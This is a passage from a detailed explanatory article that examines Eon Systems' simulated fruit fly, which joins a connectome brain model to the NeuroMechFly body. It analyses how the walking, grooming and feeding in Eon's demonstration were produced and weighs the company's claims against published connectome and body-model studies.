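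Negative commands on one side produce the sharpest turns. In one set of tests, Wang-Chen and colleagues used −0.2 for the inner legs and 1.0 for the outer ones. The inner legs stepped backward, as real flies' inner legs do in turns of more than 50 degrees. The oscillators on the two sides then run in opposite directions, and their coupling is too weak to keep the left and right legs in step.

For gentler turns, real flies mostly lengthen the strides of their outer legs, and for moderately sharp ones they also shorten those of their inner legs. The controller can do both, because a command above 1 makes steps longer than the recorded ones. The rule in *The cyborg fly* only shortens the inner steps, and Eon hasn't described its own rule. In either case, the controller enlarges or shrinks leg movements recorded during straight walking, and it has no recording of a fly turning.

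### What was trained

Eon Systems attributes the walking to slightly modified controllers that had learned to imitate real flies. Elsewhere in its post, it calls its method imitation learning, which means training a program to reproduce recorded behaviour. The Transmitter attributes the walking to deep reinforcement learning but doesn't give a source.

The published body comes with some trained parts, but they don't control the legs:

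| Part of NeuroMechFly v2 | How the developers produced it |
|---|---|
| Shape of each step | Copied from film of one fly |
| Oscillators and the coupling between them | Fixed equations with fixed settings |
| Rules for stuck legs | Written and set by hand |
| Head stabilisation | Network trained to predict neck angles |
| Estimates of distance and heading | Linear fit to simulated walks |
| Detection of obstacles | Network trained on labelled views |
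| Choice of direction around an obstacle | Network trained by reinforcement learning |

The last network had the most control over where the fly went. It received visual features and odour readings, and was rewarded for approaching a smell without hitting a pillar. Training took 500,000 decisions, or about seven hours of simulated time. But the network only chose how sharply to turn, once every 50 ms, and the hybrid controller still moved the legs. EPFL's software documentation gives that controller's default settings, including a frequency of 12, an amplitude of 1 and a convergence rate of 20.

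No walking controller in the v2 paper therefore fits Eon's description. The company may have used "trained" loosely to describe steps copied from a real fly, but the reference to imitation learning makes this less likely. Eon may instead have trained a new controller for the same body. That would match The Transmitter's report, but it would be more than a slight modification.

The closest published match is the work of Özdil and colleagues, who added muscles to NeuroMechFly and trained networks to make one front leg follow recorded movements. They used reinforcement learning, with a reward that averaged three scores for how closely the leg matched the recording in position, joint angle and speed. Training took about 96 hours on a desktop processor. Eon's fly, however, walks on six legs and, as far as anyone outside the company can tell, has no muscles.

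Eon could have made a fly walk without training anything. *The cyborg fly* connected descending neurons to the unmodified hybrid controller with a fixed formula, and the body walked. FlyWire has no nerve cord, so the leg movements in Eon's fly must have come from people's design choices, recordings of real flies or training. The Decoder contrasted Eon's approach with earlier projects that relied on reinforcement learning. That contrast is accurate for the brain model, which nobody trained, but may not be for the legs.

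If Eon trained a controller, nobody outside the company can tell which recordings or rewards it used. The most important unknown is whether any training included the brain model. If a network learned to convert simulated brain activity into good walking, it could have compensated for errors in that activity, and the walk would be weaker evidence that the brain model is accurate.

Eon could answer this by releasing the controller. A clear enough video might also help, because the published oscillators repeat the same three steps in every cycle, while a trained network would probably vary them. An outsider could measure the joint angles in the video over several cycles of straight walking on flat ground and compare them with the public recording.

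### Flybody, and why Eon's fly stays on the ground

Eon could have chosen flybody, a virtual fly whose controller did learn to walk. Vaxenburg and colleagues built it at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia with researchers from Google DeepMind. They made its shell from microscope images of an adult female. According to Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* (2024), it has 66 joints with a total of 102 directions of movement. EPFL counts each direction as a joint, so NeuroMechFly's 87 joints should be compared with flybody's 102 directions. Flybody also runs in the MuJoCo simulator, to which its developers added the adhesion feature.

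The two bodies differ mainly in how they produce a step. Flybody uses an artificial neural network instead of separate oscillators or a library of recorded steps. Vaxenburg and colleagues trained the network on videos of real flies and rewarded it for reproducing their movements. The network receives a command, such as to walk at 2 cm/s while turning left, and computes the joint movements. It can respond to situations that aren't in any one recording, but the cause of a leg movement is spread across its learned weights, whereas an engineer can find the exact equation or rule responsible in the hybrid controller.

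Flybody can also fly. Its wings have joints, and the developers added a model of the forces that air exerts on a moving body. They trained a second network to control flight, and with it the body could fly straight at 30 cm/s, turn and evade a threat.

Eon's virtual fly cannot leave the ground. In NeuroMechFly v2, the wings are fixed to the thorax, and Wang-Chen and colleagues list aerodynamics among the features for future work. Even if a descending neuron signaled take-off, the body could not fly without wing joints, simulated air forces and a controller to keep it upright.

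Keeping the body upright in flight is hard even with suitable wings. *The cyborg fly* fitted flybody with simulated flight muscles and drove them with spikes from simulated connectomes that include the nerve cord. The muscles beat the wings of a tethered fly, but a free fly tipped past 45 degrees within 28 to 245 ms. An added controller kept it up for at most 540 ms. Only flybody's trained flight network kept it in the air, and the descending neuron DNa04 could then steer it. The study had to use NeuroMechFly for walking and flybody for flight, so its fly could not take off from a walk.

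Eon doesn't explain why it preferred NeuroMechFly. One practical advantage is that Wang-Chen and colleagues had already matched the body's eyes to the visual model that Eon uses. Speed may now be another advantage. EPFL released new software for the body in March 2026, and EPFL's *Simulating embodied sensorimotor control with NeuroMechFly v2* reports that the software runs about twice as fast as real time on an ordinary processor, ten times as fast as the older version. The older version must therefore have needed about five seconds to simulate one second. The new software isn't compatible with old code, and Eon hasn't said which version it used.

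### The same controller with different motors

Controllers only request movements, and the fly's speed also depends on the actuators, the simulated motors or muscles that carry them out. *The cyborg fly* measured how much they matter. Its author kept the connectome and the hybrid controller fixed, converted the controller's target angles into requested torques, and sent these through several kinds of actuator:

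| Actuator | Speed with BANC | Speed with MaleCNS |
|---|---|---|
| Simple torque source with a short lag | 11.1 mm/s | 14.0 mm/s |
| Faster geared motor | 10.0 mm/s | 11.9 mm/s |
| Standard geared motor | 5.4 mm/s | 6.4 mm/s |
| Pair of simulated muscles that can only pull | 4.6 mm/s | 5.0 mm/s |

The simple torque source was as fast as the body's usual position control. An actuator's performance depended on how quickly it could follow a changing command, not on whether it was a muscle or a motor. At 12 steps a second, a slow actuator is still moving the leg toward one target when the controller sets the next one. The slow actuators also did about half as much work per millimetre travelled.

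Changing the actuator made the fly up to 2.4 times faster with BANC and 2.8 times faster with MaleCNS. Changing the connectome while keeping the same actuator altered its speed by only 9 to 26%. Some of that difference probably arose because the neurons that drive forward walking in BANC also activated DNa02 and the backward-walking neuron MDN, which made the fly drift.

Steering barely depended on the actuator. When a drum rotated around the fly, the difference in heading between left and right rotation varied by no more than about 11 degrees across actuators, which was within the variation between repeated runs. The author concluded that walking speed "belongs to the stand-in [the hybrid controller] and the actuator".

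Even the length of the physics step could affect the fly's path. With steps of 0.1 ms, the standard motor seemed to make the fly drift sideways, but the drift was a numerical error. The actuator tests used steps of 0.01 ms, a tenth as long as those for ordinary position-controlled walking.

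## Finding food, grooming with the front legs, and feeding

In the video, Eon's fly walks to food, grooms its antennae and eats. For each behaviour, the brain model handles at most the steps between sensory input and movement. People decided what triggers the behaviour and which sensory neurons the trigger activates, and software outside the brain model produces the movement.

| Step | Finding food | Grooming | Feeding |
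|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Invisible taste cue, by design | Virtual dust, by design | Contact with food, from the physics engine |
| Sensory neurons activated | Taste neurons, chosen by Eon | Johnston's organ neurons, chosen by Eon | Taste neurons, chosen by Eon |
| Path to the output neurons | Possibly the brain model | Brain model | Brain model |
| Movement | Walking controller | Front-leg controller | Proboscis movement added by Eon |
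| What ends it | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

### Walking toward a taste

A fly has to touch food to taste it, so taste can't normally guide a fly to food from a distance. Yet Eon Systems says invisible taste cues guide the walk in the video. Most likely, the software spreads the taste over the ground around the food, strongest at the banana and weaker farther away. Each foot would then taste a slightly different strength, and the fly could compare its left feet with its right.

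For a rough estimate of that difference, suppose the cue weakens with the square of the distance, as the odour does in a published example for this body, and the left and right feet are 2 mm apart. If the food is 15 mm away, directly to the left, the left feet are 14 mm from it and the right feet 16 mm, so the cue is (16/14)², or 1.31, times as strong on the left. With the food 30 degrees to the left of straight ahead, the ratio falls to 1.14, and when the fly faces the food, the cue is equally strong on both sides. A fly that turned toward the stronger side would therefore end up facing the food.

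The signal is noisy over short periods. If 20 taste neurons on the left fire at 100 Hz and 20 on the right at 77 Hz, they produce about 30 and 23 spikes in one 15 ms exchange. The difference is about 7 spikes, and random firing alone changes it by about as much. Over ten exchanges, the difference would be about three times the noise, so the brain model would have enough time to detect it.

To turn toward food, the fly has to detect the difference, and the taste signal has to reach the steering neurons DNa01 and DNa02 more strongly on the side where the food is. If the connections mostly crossed the midline, the same signal would turn the fly away. Eon states that taste input causes "feeding, turning, and slowing near appetitive food" and cites three publications. The 2024 brain-model paper tested feeding but not steering. Sapkal and colleagues studied how flies stop, which explains the slowing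 but not a turn toward food. Eon has not published the activity of DNa01 or DNa02 during the approach.

The fly could also reach the food without any steering by the brain model. A rule in the software could compare the two sides and turn the body directly, or the fly could wander until it stepped on the food, where sugar would stop it. In a short clip, a viewer could not easily tell either of these from steering by the brain model. Eon's general description of foraging fits more than one of these explanations.

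Simulations with odour show how much this matters. Minnick and colleagues placed a simulated fly in nine arenas with 32 odour sources in all. With the real wiring of BANC, the fly reached 30.25 of them on average, against 5.80 with shuffled wiring. But a hand-written rule compared the odour on the two sides and slowed the legs on the stronger side:

leg command on the stronger side = usual command × (1 − 0.8 × |*e*| × *v*)

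Here *e* measures the left-right difference and comes straight from the odour sensors. The network supplies only *v*, a single number for how attractive the odour is. This number comes from the output neurons of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning about odours. The team acknowledged that they had not shown that the connectome computes the turn.

*The cyborg fly* rebuilt this system and tested its odour rule. The rebuilt fly reached 22.8 sources, fewer than the original. Without the odour rule it reached 1.9, the same as a random walk, although the network still produced its usual *v*. With *v* fixed at 1 for every network, the fly reached 23.5 sources with the real wiring, 22.9 with shuffled wiring, and 24.8 without a working mushroom body. In this setup, the wiring affected the number of sources reached only through *v*.

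The same study tested a design closer to Eon's, with no odour rule and steering only through descending neurons. That fly reached 5.0 sources with BANC and 3.9 with MaleCNS. It did about as well when its saved commands were replayed from a rotated starting position, so that its senses had no influence. These tests used odour and other connectomes, so they don't rule out steering by taste in FlyWire. Taste on the feet may even be easier to steer by, because the feet are farther apart than the antennae. Still, these results make it risky to assume that a connectome will steer a fly to food once the right senses are connected.

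Eon could swap the left and right taste inputs to the brain model to test whether the model or a separate rule steers the fly. If the model steers, the fly should turn away from the food. If a separate rule does, the fly's path should hardly change.

### The circuit that triggers antennal grooming

Grooming has a much stronger experimental basis. Andrew Seeds, Stefanie Hampel and their colleagues activated many groups of neurons in flies and found some that made the flies groom particular parts of the body. In *A neural command circuit for grooming movement control*, they then narrowed the groups that caused antennal grooming down to individual cell types. These form a chain from Johnston's organ in the antenna, through the brain neurons aBN1 and aBN2, to the descending neurons aDN1, aDN2 and aDN3.

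The team activated the neurons with light and watched what happened when the light went off. In separate flies, they blocked the same neurons' output with tetanus toxin and moved the antennae to see whether the flies still groomed.

| Neurons | Grooming when switched on with light | Grooming in response to antennal movement when blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Johnston's organ neurons | Could continue after the light went off | Reduced |
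| aBN1 | Could continue for tens of seconds | Reduced |
| aBN2 | Could continue for tens of seconds | Reduced in one strain but not in another |
| aDN1 | Short bouts that ended before the light did | Not reduced when the team blocked all three aDNs |
| aDN2 | Lasted until the light went off | Same test as for aDN1 |

The researchers glued iron powder to the antennae and held each fly inside an electromagnet. Switching the magnet on and off once a second moved the antennae by about 31 micrometres, and the flies groomed. This linked the circuit to a physical stimulus as well as to artificial activation.

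The team also dissected out the nervous system, activated one type of neuron and measured calcium in another, since calcium rises when a neuron is active. Activating the Johnston's organ neurons excited aBN1, aBN2 and aDN1, but aDN2 only weakly. aBN1 excited aBN2 and at least one of the descending neurons. aBN2 excited aDN1 and, through a neuron the team did not identify, inhibited aDN2. The brain model reproduces the main path from the antenna to aDN1, so Eon has good reason to expect a grooming command once it activates the right sensory neurons.

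Two of the findings raise doubts about Eon's version. The first is that blocking the Johnston's organ neurons did not stop flies from cleaning dust off their antennae, according to unpublished data mentioned in the paper. The paper suggests that small particles are unlikely to move the antennae far enough to activate these neurons, and that touch-sensitive bristles on the antennae detect dust instead. Eon's virtual dust therefore activates neurons that can trigger the right movement but probably aren't the ones that sense dust in a real fly.

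A real dusty fly would also clean more than its antennae. *Somatotopic organization among parallel sensory pathways that promote a grooming sequence* describes flies grooming their heads in order, starting with the eyes and then moving to parts such as the antennae and proboscis. The head has more than 1,000 bristles, and activating the neurons of different groups of bristles makes flies aim their legs at different parts of the head. Eon's account includes only the antennae, so its simulated fly leaves out the first step, cleaning the eyes.

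The aDNs are also an awkward readout because, although they can trigger grooming, flies still groom without them. Other descending neurons must therefore be able to carry the command. aDN1, the only aDN Eon names, is also a weak trigger. Flies in which the team activated it with heat spent 4.8% of their time grooming their antennae, compared with 66.1% for one aBN2 strain. A programmer can compensate by starting a full grooming movement whenever aDN1 fires enough, but the program then determines how long and how vigorously the fly grooms.

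### DNg12 and the front legs

Flies use a type of descending neuron called DNg12 to groom the front of the body. BANC includes these neurons' connections in the nerve cord, so their effect on motor neurons can be traced. Minnick and colleagues activated all 45 DNg12 cells in their network and recorded the motor neurons of each pair of legs. The front-leg motor neurons fired at 24.6 Hz, those of the middle legs at 0.008 Hz and those of the hind legs at 0.029 Hz. In shuffled networks, the front-leg rate was 0.13 Hz.

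When the team gave every neuron in the network random background input at 2 to 10 Hz, DNg12 still raised the leg motor neurons' firing rate by 6 to 10 Hz, with at least 94% of the increase in the front legs. At 20 Hz, DNg12's pathway was the only one tested that still worked. The wiring alone therefore routes this grooming command to the correct legs. Eon's software has to supply that step because FlyWire's map ends at the neck.

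Activity in the front-leg motor neurons does not establish that the fly is grooming, because their firing rates don't show whether a leg sweeps over an antenna or just stiffens. When the team activated DNg12 in the simulated body, the fly walked 1.8 mm/s faster because the walking controller converted activity in those motor neurons into larger steps. Shuffled wiring produced a similar increase.

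### How the head, antennae and legs work together

Real antennal grooming involves the head and antennae as well as the front legs. In *Centralized brain networks underlie body part coordination during grooming*, Özdil, Arreguit and colleagues (2024) filmed tethered flies with five cameras and reconstructed the joint angles of all three. They triggered grooming by activating Johnston's organ neurons with light or by puffing air at the antennae.

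Two patterns made up more than 70% of the grooming events that the team classified in ten flies. To clean both antennae, a fly lowered its head and brushed each antenna with the leg on the same side. To clean one antenna, it moved both front legs toward that side, rolled its head to bring the antenna closer and lifted the other antenna out of the way.

The researchers could not measure contact forces in living flies, so they replayed the recorded movements in NeuroMechFly and changed one part at a time:

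- With the head held level during two-sided grooming, the antennae met the soft, segmented feet more often and the firmer tibiae less often. The tibia, just above the foot, pressed harder on the antenna.
- Without the head roll during one-sided grooming, a leg hit the antenna that the fly was not cleaning.
- With the other antenna left near its resting angle instead of raised to 60 degrees, it blocked one leg from reaching the target.

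The team then tested whether each body part's movement depends on sensory feedback from the others. They fixed the head in place, removed the front legs or removed the antennae, and tried every pair of these changes. The remaining parts kept their usual coordination. Flies without front legs still rolled their heads and lifted one antenna, as if the legs were there. Coordination evidently doesn't require feedback about the position of the other parts, so the nervous system must send coordinated commands to all of them.

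To find where those commands arise, Özdil and colleagues extracted a grooming network of 827 neurons from the connectome. The sensory neurons made few connections with the motor neurons or with the premotor neurons, which connect directly to the motor neurons. The premotor groups for different body parts also had few connections with one another. Most links ran through central neurons that contact several premotor groups, so these central neurons are the best candidates for coordinating the movement.

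The team then simulated the network, keeping the wiring fixed and training the connection strengths and time constants until the output matched recorded movements of the head and antennae. In several of the 30 trained versions, a slightly stronger signal from one antenna made the network lift only the opposite antenna. Two linked circuits produce this one-sided response. Excitatory neurons in the first amplify a small difference between the sides, while inhibitory neurons called c23 in the second suppress the competing movement.

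John (2026), in *Searching for Links Between Brain and Behavior in the Fruit Fly*, reports that researchers tested this prediction for the version published in *Nature Communications*. When they used light to activate c23 in flies that were grooming their antennae, the flies stopped almost immediately. At least for this type of neuron, the simulation correctly predicted a new result and did not just fit old recordings.

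Even this detailed model did not move the legs, whose motor neurons are in the nerve cord. Its outputs were the up-and-down angles of the antennae and head. The team could not identify the motor neurons for head roll in the brain map. They also removed differences between the left and right sides of the connectome, because errors in the map could create a false preference for one side. Eon has not reported a similar correction, so its fly might favour one antenna for reasons unrelated to the dust.

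### Did Eon use these recordings?

The recordings would have suited Eon's purpose well because they contain real grooming movements, already expressed as joint angles that NeuroMechFly can replay. Eon cites the study only once in the text, next to NeuroMechFly v2 in a list of work on body models. It doesn't mention the study when explaining grooming, and never says that it used the recordings.

Eon writes that its controllers learned by imitation to reproduce "particular fly behaviors". These recordings are an obvious candidate for grooming, but Eon could have filmed its own flies, used other data or designed the movement by hand. If the fly's head in the video rolls to one side while the opposite antenna lifts, that would suggest Eon used recordings of this kind, since a simple hand-made leg movement would probably leave those details out. Tangermann describes the fly as rubbing its front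 feet together, which real flies do to clean their legs, but a press description is too imprecise to show what the controller does.

Replaying a recording would also limit what the brain model could control to when grooming starts and, if the software reads the left and right descending neurons separately, which antenna to clean. The legs would follow the same path wherever the dust was. Tethered flies don't have to hold themselves up, so Eon would need to keep the other four legs steady while the front pair moved.

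The hobbyist's simulated fly flailed instead of grooming, which shows how much this step matters. The brain model doesn't supply leg positions, so the hobbyist had to invent them. *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* gives errors in calculating these positions and the collisions between legs as a possible cause of the flailing.

### Stopping to groom, and stopping grooming

A fly that kept walking while it cleaned its antennae would probably tip over. The tripod gait supports the body on three legs at a time, one of them a front leg, so lifting both front legs to groom would leave only two legs for each step. The fly therefore stops and stands on its middle and hind legs. In the virtual body, walking and grooming also use the same front-leg joints, so the software has to give control to one or the other.

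Sapkal and colleagues found that inhibition within the brain stops real flies from walking when they feed, while the Brake neurons stop them when they groom. FlyWire lacks most of the Brake circuitry, so the pause in Eon's video probably depends more on added software when the fly grooms than when it eats.

Wiring inside the brain might still help the fly stop. In *The cyborg fly*, touching one antenna slowed the MaleCNS fly from 9.4 mm/s to between 0.3 and 1.4 mm/s when the input that made it walk was moderate. With the full walking input, it slowed only from 14.5 to about 13.7 mm/s. BANC showed neither effect. If Eon's fly behaves like the MaleCNS fly, whether it stops on its own would depend on how strongly Eon drives it to walk.

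In a living fly, activity in aBN1 and aBN2 can keep grooming going after the stimulus ends, possibly because the two excite each other, though the evidence for the connection from aBN2 back to aBN1 is weak. Activity in c23 can cut grooming short. Some flies groomed more when researchers activated the interneurons after removing the antennae, so feedback from the antennae may also limit grooming.

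In the brain model, the effect of an input fades within a few tens of milliseconds unless a loop of excitatory neurons sustains it. The simplest way to end a grooming bout is therefore to reduce the virtual dust as the legs brush the antennae. Once the dust was gone, the sensory neurons would stop firing, and the descending neurons would stop soon after. This would be a closed loop if contact between leg and antenna removed the dust, but closer to a timer if the dust disappeared at a fixed rate whenever the grooming command was on.

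The software also needs some way to keep the fly from switching in and out of grooming every few exchanges. This could happen if grooming stopped as soon as the dust fell just below the starting level, because a little more dust would start it again. A lower level for stopping than for starting would prevent this, as would a minimum length for each bout.

### From sugar to the proboscis

Feeding is the only behaviour for which the brain model contains the real motor neuron, MN9. The model needs extra software only at the two ends of the pathway, to turn contact into sensory spikes and MN9's activity into movement.

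That last conversion is still substantial. The published NeuroMechFly body has a joint for the rostrum, which MN9 lifts, and another for the haustellum, the next segment of the proboscis. Eon's count of 87 joints includes neither, and neither has a ready-made controller, so Eon had to supply the movement. MN9 alone also doesn't extend the whole proboscis. *The cyborg fly* connected simulated motor neurons to a jointed proboscis and applied sugar to the labellum. The rostrum extended in all five runs with each connectome, but the haustellum extended only with MaleCNS. Eon names only MN9, so its software may treat that one neuron's activity as a command to extend the whole proboscis.

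The same study tested how much of the wiring this response needs. With sugar input at 200 Hz, MN9 fired at 20.1 Hz in BANC and 51.0 Hz in MaleCNS. MN9 stopped firing when the author shuffled connections across the whole nervous system or within broad classes of neurons, but kept firing when the author exchanged partners only within the same cell type. Shuffling the synapse counts while keeping the same partners nearly silenced it. Feeding therefore depends on which cell types connect and how strongly, but not on the exact cells within each type.

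The firing rate is much less certain. Minnick and colleagues ran BANC with the same neuron equations and the same 200 Hz input, and MN9 fired at only 1.9 Hz. The two studies used different synapse data, with 35.7 million and 41.8 million synapses, and *The cyborg fly* also corrected some of the wiring. When Minnick and colleagues added weak background input of 2 Hz to every neuron, the response fell to 0.35 Hz, too low to pass their test. Real brains always have background activity, so a feeding response that works well in a model without it may be more fragile than it looks.

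### Sugar under the feet

According to Eon Systems, sugar on the simulated fly's legs can trigger feeding, as it does in real flies. But in BANC and MaleCNS, sugar on the legs never made MN9 fire, and the synapse counts show that the signal is too weak to do so.

MN9 is a pair of cells that together receive 4,608 input synapses in BANC. Minnick and colleagues traced 349 of these (7.6%), or about 175 per cell, to neurons that relay signals from the labellum's sugar neurons. In this neuron model, a resting cell needs spikes through about 162 excitatory synapses at once to fire. If all these relay neurons were excitatory and fired together, one spike from each would be just enough to make an MN9 cell fire.

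For the sugar neurons of the legs, the corresponding share is 0.02%, or about one synapse. A neuron in the model can fire at most about 450 times a second, and even at that rate one synapse would raise MN9's voltage by only about 0.6 mV. MN9 needs a rise of 7 mV to fire, so stronger sugar can't make it fire by this route.

Longer routes don't help much. *The cyborg fly* reports that in BANC, these routes carry more inhibition than excitation for every leg. Every leg sugar neuron in the two maps has outgoing connections, so unconnected sensory neurons don't explain the failure. In a living fly, something that synapse counts don't capture must strengthen the signal. Hunger is one candidate, because it changes how taste circuits respond. Some synapses may also be much stronger than the models assume.

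The weak leg pathway limits how the meal can begin. A walking fly's feet usually reach food before its mouth does, and the retracted proboscis may not touch the food. In real flies, taste on the feet can make the proboscis extend, after which the labellum tastes the food directly. A simulated fly with only the second step could stand over its food without ever tasting it. To avoid this, Eon would have to place the food against the mouth, extend the proboscis by a rule, or let the feet activate the mouth's taste neurons. Eon's post doesn't make clear which it did. It describes the feeding setup partly in the future tense, as something the team "will" place in the environment, so it reads more like a plan than a record of what happened in the video.

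### Escape and backward walking

Eon discusses two other behaviours that it did not show. The first is escape from a looming object, which activates the correct descending neurons in the brain model, but the body has no matching movement. The brain's part of escape also works in BANC. When Minnick and colleagues drove the looming-sensitive LPLC2 neurons at 40 Hz, the giant fibre fired at 44.7 Hz, and it did not fire in shuffled networks. Although the simulated body can't jump or fly, Eon could add a controller that makes it run away.

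The walking controller can already run its steps in reverse, so the software needs only a signal to make the body walk backward. The backward-walking neuron MDN could provide that signal, but Eon does not describe a stimulus that would make the simulated brain send it.

Results from other connectomes suggest that finding one may take some work. Minnick and colleagues stimulated LC16, a type of visual neuron that makes real flies retreat through MDN, at up to 1,500 Hz, and the leg motor neurons did not respond. In *The cyborg fly*, touching one antenna made the MaleCNS fly move backward in 27 of 32 runs when nothing was driving it to walk forward, but the BANC fly did not respond this way. Touching the antennae could therefore trigger a retreat as well as grooming. If Eon connects MDN to the body, it will have to check whether its virtual dust produces grooming or a retreat.

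## What the demonstration is evidence for

Eon made much stronger claims when it announced the fly than when it later explained it. Andregg called it "a real uploaded animal". In a passage that Clark sent to a mailing list, Wissner-Gross told readers they were watching "a copy of a biological brain", not an animation, and said that emulating a mouse was now a question of scale, not kind. Eon Systems' *Upload the Human*, apparently a preview copy of the company's home page, makes the boldest claims. It describes a fly that responds to light, navigates, grooms, walks and feeds, all "emerging from the connectome alone", and then adds "No hand-coded behaviors. No machine learning." Readers also quoted the "connectome alone" phrase from the live site.

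In the technical post of 10 March, Eon Systems qualified or contradicted most of this:

| Launch material | Technical post |
|---|---|
| The fly is a real uploaded animal | The fly integrates published models and is best understood as a platform for research and demonstration |
| No hand-coded behaviours | The team chose the mappings between brain and body by hand |
| No machine learning | The body's controllers learned by imitation |
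| The fly responds to light | Visual activity has little influence on what the fly does |
| Behaviour emerges from the connectome alone | The results don't prove that structure is enough for everything a fly does, which will probably also take learning, better motor interfaces and more recordings |

Eon may have meant the home page's claims to apply only to the brain model, since the same passage cites the 2024 *Nature* paper. "No hand-coded behaviors" fits that model but not the fly in the video.

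The claim that the demonstration is "not an animation" is closer to the truth, because the virtual fly's path depends on simulated forces and the commands it receives rather than on frames set in advance. But the leg movements still come from outside the simulated brain, most likely from recordings of real flies.

The stronger version of the claim was still circulating in December 2026, when Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* stated that none of the fly's motion was a recording and repeated the 91% figure.

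### "Conscious in a limited sense"

In his launch thread, Andregg wrote that nobody knows what the fly's experience is, but that Eon took the possibility of experience seriously and was working to give the fly a rich environment instead of a test box. He went further when a reporter from The Verge asked whether he stood by his claims. According to the article, as reproduced by Techyes, he said the research group and its academic collaborators think the fly "is conscious in a limited sense, it can smell, see, taste, etc."

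The only reason he gave is that the fly can sense things. Eon's caveat about vision undercuts the claim that the fly can see. Sensing is also too low a standard, because any program that registers contact with food would meet it.

In September 2026, after hobbyists had connected a newer connectome to video games, Mineault disagreed and wrote that virtual fly brains are not conscious. Eon's technical post does not mention consciousness, and the company has not proposed a measurement that could settle the question.

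### A script with three rules

Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston's essay *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* contains the most important objection to the video as evidence. Replace the connectome with a short script: if there is dust, groom; if there is sugar, feed; otherwise, walk forward. The argument runs as follows:

1. The virtual body has controllers that produce fly-like movement whenever they receive the right command.
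2. The events in the video call for only a few commands, one at a time.
3. Three rules could send those commands at the same moments.
4. The video would therefore look much the same without the connectome, so it can't show that the connectome matters.

The Carboncopies Foundation supports the first two steps. It compares the body model to a filter that smooths out errors, turning even a noisy or badly timed signal from the brain model into a clean walking step. It also suspects that the simulation is "railroaded", meaning the surroundings leave only one sensible action at each moment. If so, a viewer can't tell whether the brain model selected the action or the set-up left no alternative.

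A script could perform the task, which shows how little the task demands. This argument does not assume that Eon used one.

How much the video should change anyone's mind depends on what one compares the real wiring with. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the video = odds before × P(video | real wiring) / P(video | alternative)

In the video, the fly walks, grooms, walks again and eats. If these are treated as four choices among three behaviours, a network that chose at random would get all four right about once in 81 attempts (3⁴). If a fly with the real wiring nearly always gets them right, it would be about 81 times as likely as the random network to produce this sequence. The script would be just as likely to produce it as the real wiring, so the video is no evidence for the real wiring over the script. A wrongly wired network would also be almost as likely to produce it if people adjusted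 the network's settings until the clip looked right. Eon hasn't said how many runs it recorded or how often it changed its settings between them.

Srinivas Turaga told The Transmitter that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly. That is plausible for walking, which needs only some activity in oDN1, or none if the controller has a default speed, but less so for eating, because sugar almost never made MN9 fire in the shuffled versions of the 2024 brain model. If Eon shuffled its network in the same way and kept its other settings, its fly would probably walk up to the banana but not eat it.

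The wiring may matter even though the video can't show that it does. In Eon's loop, the brain model probably carries the signal from sugar to MN9 and from the antenna to aDN1, because the 2024 model did both without a body. The video adds almost nothing to that evidence, but it does provide an engineering result by showing that the brain and body models can run together and exchange signals for at least the length of a clip.

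### Where a script and a connectome would differ

Eon could have chosen situations in which the brain model and the script give different answers. The 2024 tests of the brain model supply several:

| Situation | Three-rule script | Brain model |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar alone | Feeds | MN9 fires |
| Sugar with enough bitter | Feeds | MN9 almost stops firing |
| Weak sugar, with the Ir94e taste neurons active | Feeds | MN9 fires less |
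| Strong sugar, with the Ir94e taste neurons active | Feeds | MN9 still fires |
| Touch neurons of the antenna that barely excite aBN1 | Grooms | Little or no grooming command |

The food in the video belongs in the first row, where the two agree. The demonstration would have been better if the fly had walked up to a bitter-tasting banana and refused it, and Eon says it can already activate the bitter-sensing neurons.

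A programmer could add a rule for bitter, and another for every case after that, so no finite set of tests can rule out a script completely. But a script needs another rule for each new case, while the brain model gets the cases in the table right with the same wiring and one fitted number. The more situations a model handles without preparation, the harder it is to attribute its behaviour to the programmer. Eon prepared the three behaviours in its video individually.

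Aurelia Song, who helped found Eon and now advises it, defended the result on related grounds in an online discussion. She pointed out that a map of connections with very simple neurons might have produced nothing like animal behaviour. It did produce some, which she takes as weak evidence that brains will be fairly easy to simulate. This is a reasonable reading of the 2024 paper, but the video adds little support, because its fly-like movement would have appeared in any case.

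### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Bing Wen Brunton's group built a virtual animal that moves convincingly but is not evidence of how a real animal works. They connected the simulated nervous system of a worm to the body of a fly, trained the combination to walk, and called it a "digital sphinx". The Transmitter reports that they had begun in December 2025, before Eon's video came out. Brunton then rushed to include the sphinx in a talk at a March conference while working on the preprint.

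The brain is the connectome of an adult *C. elegans*, a nematode with 302 neurons. As in Eon's brain model, synapse counts set the strength of each connection and transmitters set its sign. Most of the worm's neurons don't fire spikes, so the team gave each one an activity level that varies smoothly. They did not train the connections or the neurons.

The team used flybody, the virtual fly from Janelia, as the body. It has 42 actuators for its six legs and 148 sensors that report the angles of the legs and body and how those angles are changing. The team sent these readings to the worm's 82 sensory neurons by random projection, which gives each neuron its own random mixture of the readings. They did not distinguish between kinds of sensory neuron, so a cell that detects chemicals in a living worm could receive a signal about the bend of a fly's knee.

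An artificial network called the decoder converts the activity of the worm's motor neurons into a torque for each of the 42 actuators, passing the information through a bottleneck of 16 numbers. The team trained the decoder by deep reinforcement learning to make the legs follow joint movements recorded from real walking flies.

The sphinx walked with realistic joint angles and coordinated its six legs. The worm's neurons also showed a strong rhythm, but only because the sensors fed the legs' rhythm back into them. A fly has about 69 motor neurons for each leg, and these more than 400 leg motor neurons outnumber all the neurons in the worm. Brunton and colleagues conclude that we can learn nothing about either animal from the model.

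They compare the worm's role to reservoir computing, in which a fixed network produces many varied signals and a trained reader learns to combine the useful ones. The fixed network doesn't have to be a good model of anything. All the learning in the sphinx happens in the decoder, so they expect that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, who was not involved, similarly told The Transmitter that even 300 neurons provide enough varied activity for a trained network to turn into leg movements.

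Brunton and colleagues want researchers to keep working on virtual animals. They ask modellers to connect the brain's inputs and outputs to the correct sensors and muscles, and to use their models to make predictions that experiments on real animals can check.

### The reviewers ask for random networks

The journal eLife published the study on 17 August 2026 with an editors' assessment and three reviews. The editors call the work valuable and the evidence for its basic claim solid, but ask for more analysis and a better description of the methods.

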